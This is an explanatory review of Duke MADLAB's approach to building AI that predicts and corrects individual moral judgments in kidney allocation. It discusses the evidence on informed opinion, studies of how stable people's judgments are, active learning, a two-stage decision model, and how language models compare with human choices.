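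Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore overstate the evidence when they call the hypothesis confirmed. The most favorable result that Clarke and colleagues report comes from a 1981 Canadian experiment in which students read a longer essay and further material, then discussed the issue. About half had supported the death penalty beforehand, and 71% opposed it afterwards, but only 39 students took part.

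Larger and longer studies found weaker evidence for the claim that knowledge reduces support for the death penalty. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, compared 190 students in a 40-hour course on the death penalty with 82 students in other courses. Support fell modestly, and most of those who took the course still favored the penalty at the end. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, found no support for the claim. Even supporters who cared little about retribution kept their opinions. However, *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (2022) reports qualified support for the claim among 122 students.

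The choice of facts is a further difficulty for AID. *Testing Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* noted that earlier studies had assumed an objective set of facts about the death penalty and had looked only at how those facts affected its supporters. Its 187 undergraduate participants each received information from only one side, either for or against the death penalty. If "informed" can mean having read one side's facts, whoever selects the facts may be able to influence the idealized judgment.

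AID can work even if Marshall was wrong about the death penalty. If informed people still support it, a good model should predict that support. But the researchers have to decide which facts to provide, for how long, and whether people may discuss them. A lesson on how often heavy drinkers lose a new kidney could shift the weight people give to drinking in one direction, while a lesson on the causes of addiction could shift it in the other.

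### When the corrections disagree

The corrections can also conflict, because correcting ignorance means adding facts and correcting confusion may mean removing them. Suppose a participant gives drinking a large penalty when she sees three features and almost none when she sees nine. The longer list may have overwhelmed her, or she may have learned something from it that excuses the drinking. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from legitimate sensitivity to context, and they give no rule for which correction should take priority.

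Researchers could make some progress by adding only details the participant has already called irrelevant. If these change how much weight she gives to drinking, confusion is the more likely explanation. If only relevant details change it, the shorter list probably left out something she cares about.

A consensus about bias can be mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that a bias is a factor that people think should not affect their own decisions. He imagined that North Carolina counts a criminal record against kidney patients and California does not. After some years, North Carolinians might notice that their rule disadvantages Black patients, and Californians might notice that people who had contributed to the community were dying while murderers received kidneys. He would let each state learn from the other's experience, and he thinks it may be acceptable if they never agree.

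But he also said it would be horrendous for a state never to give a kidney to a Black patient. If the state's residents sincerely endorsed that policy, it would not be a bias by his definition, so the objection to it has to come from outside their standards. His answer to the general worry is that no method is perfect. A machine built today will probably contain some of our moral errors, just as one built a century ago would have learned the errors of that era.

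It is also hard to tell whether a corrected judgment is a better one. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) raises this problem for a different system, which learns from the verdicts of hospital ethics committees. An AI that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because later diagnoses show which early scans they misread. No comparable evidence shows which verdicts a committee got wrong, so the AI can at best match the committee. AID's corrections are meant to improve on the human judgments it learns from. Researchers can partly check these corrections by informing a participant, letting her rest and asking her again, but this tests only whether the model predicted her informed judgment, which could still be wrong.

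Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also doubt that trade-offs learned from easy cases carry over to hard ones, such as whether to give a child three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. They still favor training AI on very large numbers of simple cases, much as MADLAB does. They argue that people judge simple cases well but cannot keep every detail of a complicated one in mind, and that a computer might combine what it has learned from the simple ones.

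### A moral GPS

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare their proposed adviser to satellite navigation. Drivers know they are often ignorant and confused about the route, so they trust the GPS even when it contradicts their instincts. In the slides that followed the book, Schaich Borg describes "moral GPSes" that the lab is developing. Users would build a model of their own moral judgments, then inspect and correct it while they are calm and have time to think. Later, under pressure, they could check what their calm and rested selves would think and see which of their decisions do not fit the model. The lab started with kidney allocation and is extending the approach to other scarce medical resources and to hiring and promotion.

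In the 2021 paper, researchers infer from experiments how a person's judgments would change, whereas users of a moral GPS approve the changes themselves. This makes it harder to accuse the lab of imposing its standards. But a calm user can still be misinformed or prejudiced, so this kind of correction works best for errors that come from haste, fatigue or strong emotion.

Stephen Cave and colleagues warned in 2019 that people who depend on a moral AI may lose their skill at moral judgment and fail to notice when the AI is wrong. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics announcing Sinnott-Armstrong's planned phone app also raised the question of whether the app would make people "morally lazy". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply in their paper, without offering evidence, that these dangers are overblown, can be minimized, and are outweighed by the mistakes a moral AI would prevent. In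 the interviews with Sergay, Schaich Borg took the worry more seriously and said decision makers might stop practicing moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong answered that a committee would still make every decision and could learn from the AI's corrections.

His example of how a committee would use the AI makes this answer less reassuring. The committee has an hour for ten cases and spends it on the two where the AI disagrees with its members. This is efficient, but the members get less practice on the other eight, where any error they share with the AI will go unnoticed. Such errors are likely because the AI learned from the committee's past judgments. In earlier work on intuitions, Sinnott-Armstrong called for independent confirmation, and agreement from a model of oneself is only partly independent. The comparison with GPS also fails here, since a driver finds out on arrival whether the directions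 were good.

In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (2022), O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer add that such tools would collect sensitive data about people's moral views, could not be free of outside influence, and might lead users to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. Interpretable models help with the last problem. If the AI shows that it favored patient A because of life expectancy, a surgeon can decide whether that is a good enough reason. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues similarly argue that committees could explain their decisions better by saying where their weights differ from the AI's, even when they reject its advice.

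Schaich Borg also worries that people will ignore the advice. Someone with a strong moral conviction may find it very hard to hear from a machine that the conviction conflicts with their own values. Schaich Borg expects the lab will have to tailor the presentation to each person, and says nobody yet knows the best way to do it.

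## Tests of the method's assumptions, 2022 to 2026

AID assumes that people's moral judgments are steady enough to measure and that a fairly simple model can capture them. Since 2022 the lab and its collaborators have tested both assumptions, partly with money from OpenAI. eWeek reported that OpenAI had awarded $1 million to a MADLAB project called "Making Moral AI", led by Sinnott-Armstrong with Schaich Borg as co-investigator. According to its public description, the project aims to develop algorithms that predict human moral judgments when relevant features conflict in medicine, law and business. The description doesn't mention correcting those judgments for ignorance or bias, which is the distinctive part of AID.

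According to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, the grant would end in 2025, and Sinnott-Armstrong had said he was not allowed to talk about the work. But Duke University's *Making Moral AI* page gives the grant's dates as July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026. Three of the group's papers nevertheless acknowledge funding from OpenAI. Two measure how often people change their answers, and the third models how people reach them. All three use kidney cases rather than cases from law or business.

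### The same question on another day

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with new names for the characters. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than a small shift around the middle of the scale.

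Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who reverses a moral judgment to two equally competent people who disagree, because in both cases there is no more reason to trust one answer than the other. A reversal would not be a problem if the person had found a good reason for it. But in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a 2020 Duke capstone project, Rehren reported that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the shifts in judgment.

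These reversals support AID's premise that raw judgments contain errors, but they also show a kind of error that the planned corrections don't cover. The correction for inconsistency removes the effects of order and wording. Here people reversed their judgments even though the order stayed the same and the wording hardly changed.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order. The researchers analyzed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

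When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, participants repeated their choice about 99% of the time. On the four pairs that sharply divided them, they departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%). Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

These figures are lower than the rate at which two of a person's answers conflict. If someone picks their usual patient with frequency p, two random answers of theirs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Allowing for the spread between participants, this probability is between 17% and 20% for the divisive pairs in the second study. An AI that learned from a single session would often learn an answer that the person would reject on another day.

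Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the unstable answers. In the second study, participants could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were least stable when a participant's own model gave the two patients similar scores.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, models of the same person's different sessions agreed on an average of 79.6% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap may be small partly because each session model learned from about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. The researchers also simulated a judge who always followed one fixed rule, and the session models of that judge agreed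 only 88.6% of the time. Limited data may therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking people each question once may be enough when the answers are clear or the stakes are low, but that policies on who gets a kidney should not be based on surveys that do this. The lab's kidney exchange study had asked each participant about each pair of patients only once. Its ranking of patients probably still holds, because some of the inconsistency in people's answers cancels out across 289 participants, but a model of one surgeon doesn't benefit from this averaging.

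### Moral change or noise?

An adviser modeled on one person should follow her changes of mind when she has a good reason for them, but not when she is just tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to distinguish the two. They analyzed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, each again with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

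The researchers then grouped participants by whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to their sessions were stable:

| Answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
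| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much each feature mattered |

People who stop considering some features when they make choices may be getting tired, or they may be working out what they care about. An AI should ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from the others, but it can't tell them apart because both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

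They also argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it rises with the difficulty of the choice. This pattern alone doesn't show that, since a Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights also predicts it, giving two equally valued patients a 50% chance each of being chosen. Better evidence of real change is that models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

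Instability also made people harder to predict. One type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question cannot match every answer from a person who changes theirs. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with the number of questions since training. A "moral GPS" would need regular updates for such users.

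Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, or neither. Under AID, the AI should in principle follow the person's idealized judgment. But applying this rule requires knowing why the person's judgment changed, and AID's fifth step records only which option people chose.

### Choosing the next question

Asking every question several times makes surveys longer, so choosing informative scenarios matters even more in AID's fourth step, when the scenarios are constructed. In active learning, a computer uses the answers so far to pick the question that should add the most information.

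In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested active learning on simulated judges instead of people. They compared random questions with two active methods, using at most 50 questions. The better active method, which is Bayesian, tracks which models could explain the answers so far and selects questions expected to best distinguish between them.

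Informative questions are often close calls, which people answer least consistently. Choosing informative questions still worked better than choosing questions at random when the simulated judges made errors mainly on close calls. When the judges' weights varied from question to question, this approach helped only if the variation was small.

A lasting change of mind caused more trouble. With five features, the Bayesian method generally overtook random questioning within 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a late or drastic change, it did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because answers from before the change still influenced which questions it picked.

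Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the simulated judges used if-then rules or considered features missing from the survey, while the computer modeled their judgments as a simple weighted sum. Whether active learning suits AID therefore depends on how real people combine the features.

### How people say they decide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Each participant discussed which patient features should count, chose between the patients in three pairs, and explained their choices aloud.

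Half of the participants applied a threshold to a feature or transformed it in some other way before using it. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, because a child's loss of a parent seemed enormous whether there was one child or two. Several ignored small differences. Some decided hard cases by a single prominent feature, while others gave each patient points for favorable features and compared the totals.

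The weights also shifted with context. One participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. Two said dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. Four participants changed a stated opinion during the interview. One of them had said working hours should not matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life.

These interviews support AID's practice of asking people about features directly and then inferring the weights from their choices. Most participants said that weighing features best described their approach, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. The interviews are evidence against using a plain weighted sum in the sixth step, where researchers extract a model of each person, because such a sum treats the difference between no children and one child the same as the difference between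 one and two.

The interviews also complicate the correction for ignorance. Interviewers told participants that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and some participants then counted a patient's waiting time only if it had reached that range. New information can therefore change the form of a person's rule as well as how much weight they give a factor.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Three hoped that an AI would be more objective about features they suspected they were biased about, such as dependents. Their responses are modest but direct evidence for the lab's claim that correcting bias can serve people's own standards. Another participant worried that an AI would not share their thought process, which is possible even if a model predicts all their choices correctly.

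### Editing features, then comparing totals

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that could represent many of these habits. It has two stages. An editing rule first turns each feature of each patient into points, and a second rule then compares the patients' totals. In its basic form, the model gives this probability of choosing patient A over patient B:

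P(A over B) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the patients' values for feature i, such as their numbers of dependents, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature. The sum Σᵢ adds the differences in points across the features, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability. If every editing rule multiplies its feature by a fixed weight and σ is the logistic function, the formula is ordinary logistic regression.

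Suppose someone gives one point to any patient with dependents, however many there are. If patient A has one dependent, patient B has two, and they are otherwise alike, both get one point and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A logistic regression with one point per dependent would give B a 73% chance. The full model also lets one feature change the editing rule for another, so dependents could count for more when the patient is young.

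Cousins and colleagues derive this form from five axioms, or basic conditions on a person's choices:

1. Swapping the order of two patients does not change either one's chance of getting the kidney.
2. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some possible rival would produce that probability.
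4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one separately.
5. As a weaker alternative to the fourth axiom, the same holds for all features except a chosen set of "context" features, which may alter the effects of the others.

The first three axioms imply that the person behaves as if they gave each patient a single score and compared the scores. With a logistic σ, for example, someone who picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C about 84% of the time. The fourth axiom splits the score into separate points for each feature, which gives the formula above. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets the points depend on context.

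The axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they don't prove that people decide this way. The third axiom cannot hold exactly in a survey with only a few values per feature. One of the two studies used to test the model, for example, had only 81 possible patients, so most probabilities could never arise. The axioms are better understood as a reason to try this kind of model, whose success depends on the data.

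The data came from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, which had 15 and 40 participants. The researchers also simulated five judges who used rules like those from the interviews. They trained each model on 70% of a judge's choices and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average share of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First human study | Second human study | Simulated judges |
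|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model clearly beat logistic regression only on the simulated judges, which were designed to use thresholds and similar rules. On human choices, the gain was at most one percentage point. Little improvement may have been possible, since people who contradict themselves limit any model's accuracy.

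The two-stage model's main benefit is explanation, which Cousins and colleagues illustrate with a participant they call P4. In the model, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent rather than none made a large difference, while a second added little. Extra decades of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression also found that dependents and drinking were important and crimes were not, but it missed the threshold and the interaction. Its accuracy for P4 was 0.76, against 0.78 for the two-stage model, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

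The model is a good fit for the lab's moral GPS because a surgeon could inspect a description like P4's and object to it. For one simulated judge, the researchers knew the true rule and could confirm that the model recovered its thresholds. They had no comparable way to check whether the model describes P4's actual thinking. They say user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust these models.

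The axioms also idealize human judgment slightly. Real people sometimes favor whichever patient is presented first, and the first axiom rules this out. Cousins and colleagues ask whether excluding such lapses aligns an AI with how people actually decide or with an idealized version of it. Excluding order effects aligns it with the idealized version, but ignorance and bias remain because the model learns from raw choices. If P4 overestimates the harm that drinking does to a new kidney, the editing rule for drinking will contain the same mistake, though it will be easier to spot.

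### Language models on the same cases

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text instead of a short list of moral features, so they offer a test of the lab's objections to bottom-up learning. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reused questions and human answers from the Duke group's experiments. Its researchers work at Mozilla AI and Pennsylvania State University, not at MADLAB, but John Dickerson had co-written the Duke group's kidney exchange and indecision papers.

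The team tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models mostly made the same choice as the human majority when patients differed only in age or drinking. Some models differed from the majority when patients differed only in number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents.

The models differed more from people when features conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always picked the younger patient, while people would sometimes pick an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. On the pairs that had divided participants in the stability studies, most models often chose against the human majority. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and future working hours, and less to waiting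 time.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models compared. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". Dickerson and colleagues warn that such decisiveness can hide reasonable disagreement. This is a fair criticism of using one model to advise a whole population, but it matters less for AID, which models each person separately, because a single person asked repeatedly about an easy case also gives nearly the same answer every time.

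The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on 30 choices from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more choices from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when it had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. The fine-tuned models flipped coins more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

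These results weaken the lab's complaint that bottom-up learning needs an enormous amount of new moral data, since 3,960 choices produced most of the improvement. But they only partly support learning from examples alone. The training cases described patients by age, drinking and dependents, a short list that researchers drew up in advance, so the models benefited from the kind of preparation that AID recommends. A decision tree trained on the same choices did about as well as Qwen, reaching 78% accuracy without the coin and 64% with it.

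The complaint about missing reasons is better supported. A language model can easily write a plausible justification for giving patient A the kidney, but that justification may not describe what produced the choice. A surgeon can trace a small decision tree or inspect P4's editing rules directly. On these kidney cases, the language models showed no gain in accuracy that would justify losing the ability to check how a choice was made.
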